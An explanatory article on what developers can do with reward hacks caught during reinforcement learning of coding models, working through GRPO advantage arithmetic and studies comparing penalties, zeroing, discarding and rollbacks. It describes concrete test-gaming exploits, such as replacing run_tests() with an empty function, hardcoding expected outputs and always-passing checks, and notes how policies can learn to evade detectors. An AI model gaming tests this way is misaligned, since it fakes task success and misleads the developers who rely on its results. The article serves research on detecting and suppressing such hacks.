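# Penalizing, discarding or rolling back: what to do with reward hacks detected during reinforcement learning

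## What can be done with a rollout that turns out to be an exploit?

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI model high reward in training without accomplishing the task the reward was supposed to measure. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to the gap between what developers want, which they cannot measure directly, and the score they use instead. This gap is common when models learn to write code, because automatic tests usually score the code and the model can sometimes tamper with the tests.

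A developer who catches an exploit during training can ignore it, lower its reward, leave it out of the training data, or halt the run and return to an earlier version of the model.

### How a coding model learns from its attempts

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The model receives a prompt, such as a programming problem, and generates an answer, sometimes over many turns in which it runs commands and edits files. A scoring program then assigns the rollout a number, the reward. In the simplest case, the program runs the submitted code on known inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. For tasks that involve whole software projects, according to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually collect reported bugs and their fixes from public code repositories, give the model the project as it stood before the fix, and reward it if tests that used to fail now pass.

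After a batch of rollouts, an update slightly changes the model's weights, making some of those rollouts more likely in future and others less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because for any prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible rollouts. They also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints.

Which rollouts become more likely depends on the algorithm. One common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. Under GRPO, the policy attempts the same prompt several times, often 16, and the algorithm compares those attempts only with one another. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, which many versions also rescale. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

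The same reward can give a rollout a positive advantage when the rest of the group failed and a negative one when the rest succeeded. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the group provides no learning signal. The advantage normally applies to the whole rollout, so the algorithm cannot reward a good function and punish the bad line that follows it.

### The run_tests() exploit

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a training environment around a loophole that a careless programmer could easily leave open. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with downloadable weights, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode, such as finding the median of two sorted lists. Each prompt mentions that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()".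 If the model's answer contains a function of that name, Python uses it in place of the real one. An answer that defines a run_tests() that does nothing is therefore counted as passing every test, whatever the rest of its code does.

A rollout receives 3.0 for passing all tests and another 0.5 if its code compiles, so a correct solution and the exploit both receive 3.5. An honest failure, meaning a rollout that tries the problem without tampering with the scoring and gets the answer wrong, receives 0.5 if its code compiles. The model starts out solving only about a fifth of these problems, and on the others an exploit is a much easier way to get 3.5 than a solution.

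Besides the empty function, Wong and colleagues saw rollouts in which the model wrote wrong tests to match a wrong solution, printed the test values without comparing them to anything, or defined a comparison function that never reports a mismatch.

An outcome check, a test of the result itself, exposes all of these. The developer can keep the original tests out of the model's reach and run them separately. An exploit will fail these hidden tests even though it passes its own. Alternatively, the developer can compare the test code before and after the rollout. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this comparison is enough. The model has to combine given numbers into a target value, and it can write to two files, one that states the puzzle and one that verifies the answer. To cheat, it must change the numbers, the target or the verification code. A plain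 file comparison finds any such change, even if the developer doesn't know a correct answer.

Hardcoded outputs are the second standard case. The median problem includes two examples, and a rollout's code can check for those inputs and return the expected answers, such as 2.0 for the lists [1, 3] and [2]. The test file is unchanged, so comparing files won't reveal the exploit. Hidden tests with other lists will make the code fail, but as Khalifa and colleagues stress, code with an ordinary bug can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. When they tested their models on standard programming problems, they showed each model up to three tests and hid the rest. Another language model then judged which of the passing solutions were cheats, for example because they had copied values from the visible tests.

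Some rollouts tamper with the tests but are not exploits in the strict sense of earning reward without doing the intended work. A model may overwrite run_tests() but also solve the problem, so that the tampering gains it nothing. It may also overwrite the function so badly that its code fails the tests it wrote itself. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *HACKTRACE* that a detector should learn to flag attempts whether or not they succeed, because training should discourage failed attempts too. Their example is an agent that deletes a failing test and then fails another one.

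### Outcome checks, judge models and probes

A detector, which many papers call a "monitor", is anything that flags a rollout as an exploit. Outcome checks are the most dependable kind where they apply. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) relies on them entirely. It plants known loopholes in its tasks so that a program can detect their use without human experts or judge models that may be wrong. This method requires somebody to know the loophole in advance.

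Hidden tests also miss some exploits, because a stolen solution can be correct. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from Xiaomi, gives the example of a model that had to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest. The model installed a newer release of pytest and looked up the fix in the source code. The resulting patch may pass every hidden test. To catch such an exploit, a detector has to check how the model arrived at its answer.

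A judge model is a second language model that receives the task and the rollout and gives a verdict. Wong and colleagues used a judge that returns a score from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe the evaluation and reward hacking in general terms but do not mention the run_tests() loophole. This handicap is realistic, because developers often do not know what they are looking for. The instructions also warn the judge not to take the comments in the code at face value.

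A probe is a small classifier that instead reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while generating text. A developer trains the probe on labelled examples, and it works better the more closely those examples resemble the exploits that later turn up. Wong and colleagues trained their main coding probe on general examples of deception, which included no overwritten tests. Probes are attractive partly because they take little compute. Jiang and colleagues reuse activations that the coding model has to compute anyway, and can score a rollout before the model has finished writing it.

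Judges and probes both produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a rollout is flagged. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of exploits flagged, but also the false-positive rate, the share of innocent rollouts flagged. On a set of coding answers held back from training, the main judge in Wong and colleagues' experiments had a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%. The probe had a recall of 51% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%, although the researchers had set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 5% on its own validation data.

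### The possible responses

Once a detector has flagged a rollout, the developer has five basic options. The last column applies them to the run_tests() exploit.

| Response | What the developer does | Effect on the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Keeps the reward as it is | Earns 3.5, the same as a correct solution |
| Zero | Takes away the reward that the exploit gained | Earns 0.5, the same as an honest failure |
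| Penalize | Subtracts a fixed or graded amount | Earns −2.5 if the amount is 6.0 |
| Discard | Leaves the rollout out of the update | Its reward no longer counts; the rest of the group determines the update |
| Roll back | Stops the run, restores an earlier checkpoint and trains again from there, usually after a repair | The updates since that checkpoint disappear, including any that reinforced the exploit |

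Leaving the reward alone is mostly useful in experiments, where a run without any intervention shows how much hacking would have occurred.

Setting the reward to zero is common in large training runs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge model examined submissions that had passed the tests, and those it classed as successful hacks received zero reward. The MiMo-V2.6 team also zeroed the reward for solutions that depended on a leaked answer. Their grader compares all the rollouts in a group and resets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before computing the group's average. Otherwise, under GRPO, an exploit would raise the average against which every honest rollout is measured.

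Penalties in this literature vary so much in size that a finding that they work or fail means little without the amount. Khalifa and colleagues give a pass a reward of 1 and deduct 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for a detected exploit, so even their largest penalty leaves the exploit with more reward than an honest failure, which earns 0. Wong and colleagues use a standard penalty of 3.0, which equals the reward for correctness, so a true exploit ends at 0, as if its reward had been zeroed. They also tried half and double that amount, as well as a penalty that grows with the detector's score. Jiang and colleagues deduct a score between 0 and 1 multiplied by a weight that ranges from 0.5 to 10. A pass earns 1, so at the highest weight an exploit with the maximum score ends at −9.

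Discarding is also called screening, filtering, masking or dropping. Wong and colleagues leave flagged rollouts out of the group's average and give them no weight in the part of the update that depends on reward. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes an open model for command-line work, reports that confirmed hacks are excluded from the training data and that merely suspicious rollouts can be marked for further review. It also lists penalties for reward hacking in its reinforcement learning design, so a developer can use more than one response.

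Rolling back is the most drastic choice, and it makes little sense without repairing the environment, since the restored model could find the same loophole again. In the running example, the developer would run the real tests where the model's code cannot replace them. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes similar repairs after models had copied existing solutions. The developers removed the project history and leftover files that contained the answers, and they isolated and restored the test files so that edits could not affect the score. A developer can also repair the environment and continue training from the current weights. The exploit then no longer earns reward, but the model still has the tendency it learned from earlier updates, which is the argument for returning to a checkpoint from before that tendency developed.

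### What makes one response better than another

The obvious measure is how much hacking remains. Wong and colleagues count a training run as hacked if exploits come to outnumber correct answers, or if the policy collapses into answers that are almost never correct. Because results vary between runs, they repeat each experiment ten times, each with a different seed, which fixes random settings such as the order of the training problems.

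How well the model learns the task also matters, since a model can leave run_tests() alone and still solve no problems. Wong and colleagues measure this by closing the loophole after training and counting the problems the model solves. They compare the result with the model before training, a model trained in an environment that never had the loophole, and a model trained on the loophole without any detector.

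Discarding flagged rollouts also wastes data, and rolling back can waste everything generated since the checkpoint. Each update of MiMo-V2.6 used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, about 25,000 rollouts in total, and the developer pays for all of them whether or not they contribute to learning.

Exploits may also become harder to detect. If the detector's output affects the reward, the policy may learn to write or compute in ways that make the detector less accurate. This evasion can leave a developer with a model that hacks and a detector that now fails to detect the hacks. One way to check for evasion is to compare the detector's accuracy at the start and end of training.

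The choice of response matters even with a good detector, because small error rates add up. Wong and colleagues use 256 rollouts per update. Early in training almost none of them are exploits, so at the false-positive rates above, the judge would wrongly flag about 9 rollouts in every update and the probe about 25. If a flagged rollout is an honest failure, zeroing leaves its reward at 0.5, because it had earned nothing for solving the problem. A fixed penalty of 3.0 lowers that reward to −2.5 and discourages an honest attempt. If the flagged rollout is a correct solution, either response cuts its reward from 3.5 to 0.5, which discourages the model from solving the problem. If the developer discards the correct solution instead, the model learns nothing from it.

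Detectors also miss exploits. If half of the 256 rollouts are exploits, a judge with 67% recall would let about 42 of them through, each with its full 3.5. Zeroing, penalizing and discarding don't affect these, because they act only on flagged rollouts, whereas a repaired environment stops rewarding the loophole even when its use goes unnoticed. A detector may also have a kind of exploit that it never flags. A heavier penalty on the exploits it does catch then leaves the uncaught kind as the easiest way to a high reward.

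## What does each choice do to the training update?

GRPO compares the rewards of rollouts within a group, so changing or removing a flagged exploit's reward also changes what the model learns from the honest rollouts in that group.

### One group of eight rollouts

In GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains, the group's average replaces an additional network that older algorithms train to predict how much reward to expect. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the formula for the advantage in its usual form:

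advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are, and dividing by it puts all groups on a similar scale. A common variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

Take eight rollouts on one problem in the run_tests() environment. Two are correct and earn 3.5, four are honest failures that compile and earn 0.5, and two are exploits that earn 3.5 if nobody intervenes. If the developer zeroes the exploits, the group has two rewards of 3.5 and six of 0.5, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.30. The correct solutions lie 2.25 above the mean, so their advantage is 2.25 / 1.30 = +1.73. Everything else lies 0.75 below it and gets −0.58. The same calculation for the other responses, with a detector that makes no mistakes, gives these advantages:

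| Response | Exploit's reward | Group mean | Correct | Honest failure | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 3.5 | 2.0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Zero | 0.5 | 1.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalize by 6.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Discard | none | 1.5 | +1.41 | −0.71 | none |

If exploits keep their reward, the update reinforces them as much as correct solutions. They also raise the mean reward, which weakens the reinforcement of correct solutions. Setting an exploit's reward to zero discourages it exactly as much as a wrong answer, and only a penalty discourages it more.

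Discarding a rollout has the same effect on the update as giving it an advantage of zero. In this example, a rollout would have an advantage of zero if it earned 1.5, the average reward of the other six. Discarding is therefore more lenient than it sounds, because it in effect gives the exploit a reward between those of an honest failure and a correct solution.

Rolling back does not change any of these numbers for the current group. But once the developer has repaired the environment, later attempts to overwrite run_tests() earn 0.5, so the advantages are those in the "Zero" row and no detector is needed.

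### What a heavy penalty does to honest failures

In the "Penalize" row, the honest failures have an advantage of 0. The two exploits pull the group mean down to 0.5, the reward for a failure, so this group no longer pushes the model away from wrong answers. With these rewards, the failures' advantage reaches 0 when the penalty is 3.0 × (1 + number of correct solutions / number of exploits). With a higher penalty, the update makes wrong answers more likely. If the group had one correct solution, four failures and three exploits, the same penalty of 6.0 would give the failures an advantage of +0.38.

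Some of this is desirable, since an honest failure is better than an exploit. But a very heavy penalty also shrinks the gap in advantage between correct solutions and failures, because it increases the standard deviation by which the rewards are divided. In the original group, a penalty of 12 gives advantages of +1 for correct solutions, +0.33 for failures and −1.67 for exploits. The gap between a correct solution and a failure is then 0.67, compared with 2.31 under zeroing.

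The choices differ most on problems the model cannot yet solve, which are common in this environment. Suppose a group has six honest failures, two exploits and no correct solution. Without intervention, the exploits get an advantage of +1.73 and the failures −0.58, which pushes the model strongly towards hacking. Zeroing the exploits' rewards gives all eight rollouts the same reward, and discarding the exploits leaves six failures with equal rewards, so in both cases every advantage is zero. A penalty of 6.0 reverses the signs, giving the failures +0.58 and the exploits −1.73.

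In a group with only two reward levels, like this one, the size of the penalty doesn't affect the advantages as long as it exceeds 3.0. A penalty of 3.1 also gives +0.58 and −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the distance between the two levels. Without the division, the exploits' advantage would be −0.075 for a penalty of 3.1 and −2.25 for one of 6.0, thirty times as much. Two developers who use the same penalty can therefore discourage exploits to very different degrees if only one of them divides by the standard deviation.

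The same arithmetic can favour worthless answers when the detector makes mistakes. In a few runs, Wong and colleagues saw the model's answers collapse into trivial programs, such as one that returned its input and one that printed "Hello, world!". In the run they describe in detail, nearly all the flagged rollouts were false positives by then, and penalties had pushed most rewards in some groups below zero. A few trivial programs were not flagged, so they scored higher than flagged honest attempts that were just as wrong. The updates then made the trivial programs more common until they took over. Such collapses were rare, occurring in 12 of the project's 670 training runs, and in two of those a detector's penalty was not the cause.

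### Groups in which every rollout is flagged

If all eight rollouts are exploits and each is penalized by 6.0, each ends with a reward of −2.5. The mean is also −2.5, so every advantage is zero, as it would be with a penalty of 600. Discarding all eight also leaves nothing to learn from. Penalizing and discarding therefore both provide very little correction on a problem where the policy already exploits in almost every attempt.

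Discarding can leave a group without a usable advantage even when only some of its rollouts are flagged. If one rollout remains, its reward equals the group average, so its advantage is zero. Wong and colleagues observe that when their detector flags many rollouts, the number of groups without a usable advantage can rise sharply, which effectively shrinks the batch.

A graded penalty avoids the tie, but it can reinforce the exploits that get lower detector scores. Suppose the penalty is 6.0 times the detector's score, four of the exploits score 0.9 and the other four score 0.8. Their rewards are −1.9 and −1.3, and after normalization their advantages are −1 and +1. The update therefore makes the four lower-scoring exploits more likely. The advantages would be the same if the scores differed by only 0.01. This is one way penalties can teach a model to evade the detector.

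Training libraries differ in how they handle groups whose rewards are all equal, which give no signal. According to NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL*, standard GRPO keeps these groups, but an option called dynamic sampling removes them and generates rollouts for more prompts until the batch is full. Prime Intellect's *Algorithms* explains that the prime-rl library filters individual rollouts instead. By default, it removes those with zero advantage and collects replacements.

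In the example with a penalty of 6.0, that filter would remove the four honest failures because their advantage is zero. It would remove every rollout in a group of equally penalized exploits. Replacements refill the batch, but the batch then contains more rollouts from problems where rewards still vary, and the developer has also spent compute on the rollouts that were removed.

### Why a discarded exploit can become more likely

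The probability of exploits can change even when they are left out of the update. Probabilities must add up to one, so when training makes honest failures less likely, other responses, possibly including exploits, must become more likely.

Suppose a simplified policy has three options on a problem. It solves the problem with probability 0.25, fails honestly with probability 0.5 and uses an exploit with probability 0.25. The policy has a raw score, or logit, for each option, as a language model does for each possible next word. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

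When the policy samples an option with advantage A, a policy-gradient update with a small step size h changes that option's logit by h × A × (1 − its probability). It changes each other option's logit by −h × A × (that other option's probability). A negative advantage therefore lowers the sampled option's logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable option gains the most unless it was the one sampled. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive this pattern for single tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's text, and argue that it carries over to GRPO. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) also derives it for GRPO.

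Now discard the exploits and, to keep the arithmetic simple, do not divide by the standard deviation. The average reward of the remaining rollouts is 1.5, so a solution has an advantage of +2 and a failure −1. The expected effect on the exploit's logit has two parts:

- Solutions occur with probability 0.25 and contribute 0.25 × 2 × (−0.25) = −0.125, times h.
- Failures occur with probability 0.5 and contribute 0.5 × (−1) × (−0.25) = +0.125, times h.

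These cancel, so the exploit's logit does not change. The same calculation gives a change of +0.5h for the solving logit and −0.5h for the failing logit.

The last step is to convert logits back into probabilities. For small h, an option's log-probability changes by approximately the change in its logit minus the probability-weighted average change across all options. That average is (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 0)h = −0.125h. The exploit's logit does not change, so its log-probability rises by about 0.125h. Failing loses more probability than solving gains, and the exploit receives the rest.

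The other responses need less work. When the advantages average to zero over everything the policy samples, as they do here, the change in each logit is h × probability × advantage. Subtracting the weighted average again gives the changes in log-probability:

| Response | Advantages: solve, fail, exploit | Solve | Fail | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | +1.5, −1.5, +1.5 | +0.56h | −0.56h | +0.56h |
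| Zero | +2.25, −0.75, −0.75 | +0.66h | −0.28h | −0.09h |
| Penalize by 6.0 | +3, 0, −3 | +0.75h | 0 | −0.75h |
| Discard | +2, −1, none | +0.63h | −0.38h | +0.125h |

Discarding an exploit raises its probability while the model fails the problem more often than it solves it, and lowers its probability once solutions are more common. The rise is too small to make an exploit the model's dominant behavior on its own. If the developer keeps discarding and training continues on this one problem, the exploit's probability climbs from 25% to about 26%, peaks when solving and failing are equally likely, and then declines.

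In the model, the developer's response also matters little while an exploit is rare. With probabilities of 0.20 for solving, 0.79 for failing and 0.01 for exploiting, the exploit's log-probability rises by 0.32h if the developer leaves the exploit alone, 0.28h with discarding, 0.27h with zeroing and 0.22h with a penalty of 6.0. The policy rarely samples the exploit, so the penalty rarely applies, while discouraging each failure shifts some probability to the exploit.

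Zhu and colleagues found evidence that this redistribution is strong in real language models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using only its incorrect answers, each with a negative reward. Its accuracy on a standard test with one attempt per problem rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, almost as high as the 76.3% it reached with GRPO. The training never reinforced a correct answer, so the improvement must have come from the probability taken away from wrong answers. In mathematics, much of that probability evidently goes to correct answers. In an environment with a loophole, some of it can go to exploits that the model was already fairly likely to produce.

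In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, in a similar coding environment without changing the reward for exploits. In one set of runs, they capped the number of correct rollouts counted in each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. The lower the cap, the sooner test rewriting took over. A detector that mistakenly discards correct solutions would also reduce the number of correct rollouts in each update.

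The three-option model has one problem, a perfect detector and exact averages, whereas a real update uses a few noisy samples from many problems. Its most serious simplification is that the options share no weights. In a language model, the same weights produce all three kinds of rollout on every problem, so an update that encourages one solution can also encourage an exploit that resembles it.

### One score for the whole rollout

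An exploit in the run_tests() environment usually contains an ordinary attempt at the problem, followed by a few lines that replace the test function. Both parts get the same advantage, so a penalty discourages the attempt as well as the replacement.

Comparing rollouts within a group corrects some of this. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all eight rollouts begin with the same line, the updates to that line's probability largely cancel. The penalty falls mainly on whatever the exploits share and the other rollouts lack. Zhu and colleagues also point out that when the model is almost certain of a token, as with basic grammar, a negative reward barely changes its probability. Neither effect protects a harmless habit that happens to be more common in exploits, such as writing long comments.

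Shared scores can also protect an exploit, as a variation on the group of eight shows. Suppose one of the two correct solutions also overwrites run_tests(). It solves the problem, so a detector that follows the strict definition of an exploit does not flag it. Three rollouts now contain the overwriting lines. The sum of their advantages gives a rough idea of what the update does to those lines:

| Response to the two true exploits | Sum of advantages for the three overwriting rollouts |
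|---|---|
| Leave alone | +3 |
| Zero | +0.58 |
| Penalize by 6.0 | −1.41 |
| Discard | +1.41 |

Discarding leaves only one overwriting rollout, which succeeded, so the update encourages overwriting. Zeroing encourages it less, and the penalty discourages it.

Wong and colleagues saw this happen in training. They used the environment's correct labels to discard exploits, so no true exploit contributed to the reward-driven part of the update, but hacking still broke out in four of ten seeds. In the run they examined, most of the remaining rollouts had overwritten the test function, either alongside a correct solution or in a failed attempt to cheat. They argue that without a penalty, the model gets no signal that overwriting is the bad behaviour. This explains why hacking grew by far more than the one percentage point in the three-option model. A detector that flagged every overwritten test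 function, successful or not, would remove these rollouts too.

A developer could instead penalize only the tokens that carry out the hack. Prime Intellect notes that custom algorithms in prime-rl can assign a separate advantage to each token. If an outcome check identifies the lines that replace run_tests(), the penalty could apply only to those lines. A judge that returns a single score for the whole rollout does not identify which lines to penalize.

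Rollout length also affects the update. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout before averaging over the group, so an advantage of −1.41 has a tenth as much weight on each token of a 1,500-token exploit as on each token of a 150-token one. Wong and colleagues mention this bias towards long failures as a known problem with GRPO, but consider it a minor factor in their own collapsed runs. The default in prime-rl avoids it by dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch.

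### Implementation choices that change the result

A developer can discard flagged rollouts in several ways. Wong and colleagues exclude them from the group's mean and standard deviation, as in the examples above. A simpler implementation might compute all the advantages first and then give the flagged rollouts no weight. In the group of eight, the exploits would then still raise the mean to 2.0, and the advantages would be +1 for correct solutions and −1 for failures, instead of +1.41 and −0.71. The exploits would be treated as if they had earned 2.0 rather than 1.5. In the three-option model, the simpler implementation almost doubles the growth of the discarded exploit, from 0.125h to 0.23h. If the developer sets the exploits' rewards to zero before computing the mean and then discards them, the growth falls to 0.07h.

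Discarding rollouts also makes each remaining one count for more if the update averages over those that remain instead of the whole group. With a quarter of the rollouts discarded, every change in the "Discard" row of the three-option table grows by a third, and the change for the exploit becomes 0.17h.

Some developers discard whole groups. In prime-rl, developers can define gates that inspect all the rollouts for a task, and according to Prime Intellect, a group enters training only if every gate accepts it. A gate that rejected any group containing an exploit would avoid comparing the remaining rollouts with too few others. In the example, it would also discard six honest rollouts along with the two exploits. It would reject groups most often on the problems where the model hacks most.

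Many training runs include a second term in the update, the KL term, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. Wong and colleagues keep this term for discarded rollouts, so that its total stays comparable with runs that discard nothing. A discarded exploit therefore still affects the update. Where the current model assigns the exploit's tokens a higher probability than the reference model does, the KL term lowers that probability. The effect is small, because they use a coefficient of 0.001 and advantages are around 1. Zhu and colleagues describe the practical effect of such terms as often negligible.

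The KL term in prime-rl instead compares the current model with the version that generated the rollout. That version is usually only slightly older, so the term limits the size of each step but does not pull the model back to its starting point. When the library filters out zero-advantage rollouts, it also removes their contribution to this term. Comparisons of results on discarding therefore need to account for which KL term each training run used and whether it covered the discarded rollouts.

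The main choice with penalties is whether to subtract them before or after computing advantages. Wu and Tang subtract the penalty from the reward first, so it affects the group's mean and standard deviation. The length penalty built into prime-rl is also subtracted first.

Suppose a developer instead computes the advantages of the untouched group of eight, which are +1, −1 and +1, and then subtracts the penalty of 6.0 divided by the group's standard deviation of 1.5. The scaled penalty is 4, so the exploits end at −3. The failures stay at −1 instead of rising to 0, because the exploits' full reward still counts in the mean. A group of eight flagged exploits would now produce a signal too, since each would have an advantage of zero minus the penalty. But that group contains no better rollout to reinforce, so the update makes these particular rollouts less likely, and the probability they lose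 may go to other exploits.

In the three-option model, which does not normalize, the order makes no difference to the expected update. Subtracting the penalty afterwards gives advantages of +1.5, −1.5 and −4.5, each 1.5 lower than in the "Penalize" row, and shifting all the advantages by the same amount does not change the average update. The order matters in practice because real groups are small and most implementations divide by the standard deviation.

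Multiplying is riskier than subtracting if the developer does it after computing the advantage. Halving an exploit's advantage of +1 leaves +0.5, so the update still makes the exploit more likely, but by less. If the advantage was already negative, halving it means the update discourages the exploit less.

A penalty can also depend on how a rollout compares with the rest of its group. Wu and Tang score each rollout by how strongly its activations point in a direction they associate with taking shortcuts. Only rollouts that score above the group's average lose reward, in one version 2.0 for every standard deviation above it. They exempt the low scorers so that the model gains nothing from suppressing its score further. If every rollout in a group is an exploit, those below the average still keep their full reward. An honest rollout can also lose reward in a group without exploits, because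 its score is somewhat higher than the others. Wu and Tang limit this loss by treating the standard deviation as at least 0.1, which keeps the penalties small when all the scores are nearly equal.

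## Which removes more hacking when both use the same detector?

In theory, a penalty should suppress exploits better than discarding, because it pushes the model away from them while discarding only stops rewarding them. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) tested this in real training by keeping the detector fixed and varying only how detected hacks were handled. They used an earlier version of the run_tests() environment. Their 2026 workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, extends the work and adds an environment where a medical chatbot earns partial reward for sycophancy.

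### Thirty training runs

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. Each run had 200 updates of 256 rollouts. Before training, the model replaced the test function, or tried to, in only 0.09% of its answers. Without intervention, the model discovered the loophole in every run after about 80 to 100 updates.

After training, the researchers tested each model on 113 other problems, with ten answers per problem. They gave the test function a different name, such as verify_answer(), to check that the model had not just memorized writing run_tests(). The untreated models still exploited the loophole in about 79% of their answers. In another 14%, they solved the problem but also replaced the test function.

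The study used five detectors:

- A perfect detector ran the original tests separately and flagged any answer that passed only its own version of them.
- Two degraded versions of the perfect detector had random errors, which left them 90% and 70% accurate.
- A probe had learned from examples of this exploit and two related ones, written by models that already hacked.
- A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had instructions that named overwriting the evaluation function as an example of reward hacking.

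The probe and the judge therefore had an advantage that many developers lack, because somebody already knew what the exploit looked like.

Three runs paired each detector with a penalty and three others paired it with discarding, for 15 runs per response. The penalty was again 3.0, which gives a true exploit the same reward as an honest failure. With a perfect detector, the experiment therefore effectively compares discarding with zeroing.

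### Penalties left less hacking

The penalty did better with every type of detector. The percentages below are shares of test answers, and a run again counts as hacked if exploits eventually outnumbered correct answers.

| Detector | Penalty | Discarding |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| 90% or 70% accurate | Less hacking than with discarding, though one run at 90% was hacked | More hacking than with the penalty |
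| Probe | 0% hacking, no hacked runs | One of three runs hacked |
| Judge | No run above 20% hacking | Two of three runs hacked |

Across all the detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four discarding runs and one penalty run. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or hacking in 40% to 60% of test answers.

A detector's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work. In each run that combined the probe with a penalty, the model produced at most three exploits and ten failed or unnecessary attempts among 51,200 rollouts, even though the probe classified only 80% of rollouts correctly. Since there were almost no exploits to miss, nearly all its errors must have been false positives, affecting about one innocent rollout in five. The randomly degraded detector was 90% accurate but missed a tenth of all exploits, and hacking averaged 15% across its three penalty runs. The researchers suggest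 that the probe may have picked up signs that precede hacking, but they did not test this.

The judge's accuracy fell to about 50% during training, but it still caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits, which was enough for a penalty to provide some protection. Discarding worked much worse with the same judge, partly because its many false positives left little data to learn from.

### Why discarding leaked with a perfect detector

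The 0.9% surprised the researchers. They had expected a detector would prevent hacking altogether if it removed every exploit from the training data, but hacking slowly increased in the discarding runs.

They explain this the same way as the later, longer runs described above. The filter removed every full exploit, but answers that replaced run_tests() without meeting the strict definition of an exploit stayed in the training data and became more common.

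A simple calculation shows why a penalty holds this habit back better than discarding does. Suppose the model solves a fifth of the problems and sometimes adds a fake run_tests(), regardless of whether its solution is correct. Without the fake function, its answers earn 3.5 a fifth of the time and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 1.1. The average reward for answers that include the fake function depends on the response:

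- If nobody intervenes, they all earn 3.5.
- With a penalty of 3.0, the correct ones keep 3.5 and the exploits fall to 0.5, so the average is 1.1.
- With discarding, only the correct ones remain, so the average is 3.5.

Under the penalty, adding a fake function does not change the average reward. After discarding, the fake function seems to guarantee success. In real training, failed attempts at cheating also remain, and they weaken this association because they earn only 0.5. Once the model has the habit, it will hack whenever it cannot solve the problem.

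The researchers say that penalties worked better because they specifically discourage hacking. This penalty discourages it modestly, since an exploit gets the same reward as a wrong answer. The calculation suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping the failed cases in the comparison, where they offset the successful ones.

### Discarding preserved slightly more coding ability

With a perfect detector, both responses produced models that solved more test problems than models trained without the loophole. This was unexpected, because training without the loophole should have been the ideal. The researchers suggest that models trained that way may still have learned something like a failed attempt at cheating, which would have been hard to notice. Alternatively, hacking may go together with poor reasoning, so that suppressing hacking also reduces poor reasoning. The workshop paper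 concludes more cautiously that the best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

Discarding and penalizing both hurt learning when detectors made mistakes. The correlation between a detector's accuracy during training and the model's final coding performance was 0.83 for discarding and 0.75 for penalizing.

To compare the two responses at equal accuracy, the researchers fitted two parallel lines relating performance to accuracy, one for each response. The line for discarding was 2.3 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 4.3. On a test of 113 problems, that difference is between two and three problems.

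This is probably because GRPO gives the whole answer one score, so penalizing a wrongly flagged solution also discourages the useful reasoning in it, whereas discarding the solution only loses a training example.

The researchers found no significant evidence that the gap depended on detector accuracy, but with 15 runs per response, their test could easily have missed such an effect. The gap might still widen as detectors get worse, since more innocent rollouts would be penalized, and the researchers do describe penalties as more damaging than discarding when detectors are inaccurate.

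Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers measured the detector's accuracy during training, when the response to detected hacks had already influenced what the model wrote. In runs where hacking broke out, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points on average. Two runs with the same average accuracy may therefore have started with detectors of different quality. The 2.3-point difference is a reasonable estimate of a small advantage, but it doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of changing only the response.

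### How much three seeds can show

Three seeds per setting is a small sample when the outcome is often all or nothing. Three runs without an outbreak are still consistent, at the usual 5% level, with a true outbreak chance as high as 63%.

Across all detectors, there were outbreaks in four of the 15 discarding runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. If the choice between discarding and penalizing made no difference, and five of the 30 runs would have had outbreaks anyway, chance would split them at least this unevenly about a third of the time. These counts are therefore only weak evidence that penalties are better.

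The study's significance tests do not remove this problem. The researchers averaged each test problem's results over the three seeds and ten answers, then compared the averages problem by problem. A significant result therefore means the difference would probably hold on similar problems. It is much weaker evidence that the difference would hold if somebody repeated the training with new seeds, the source of most of the variation.

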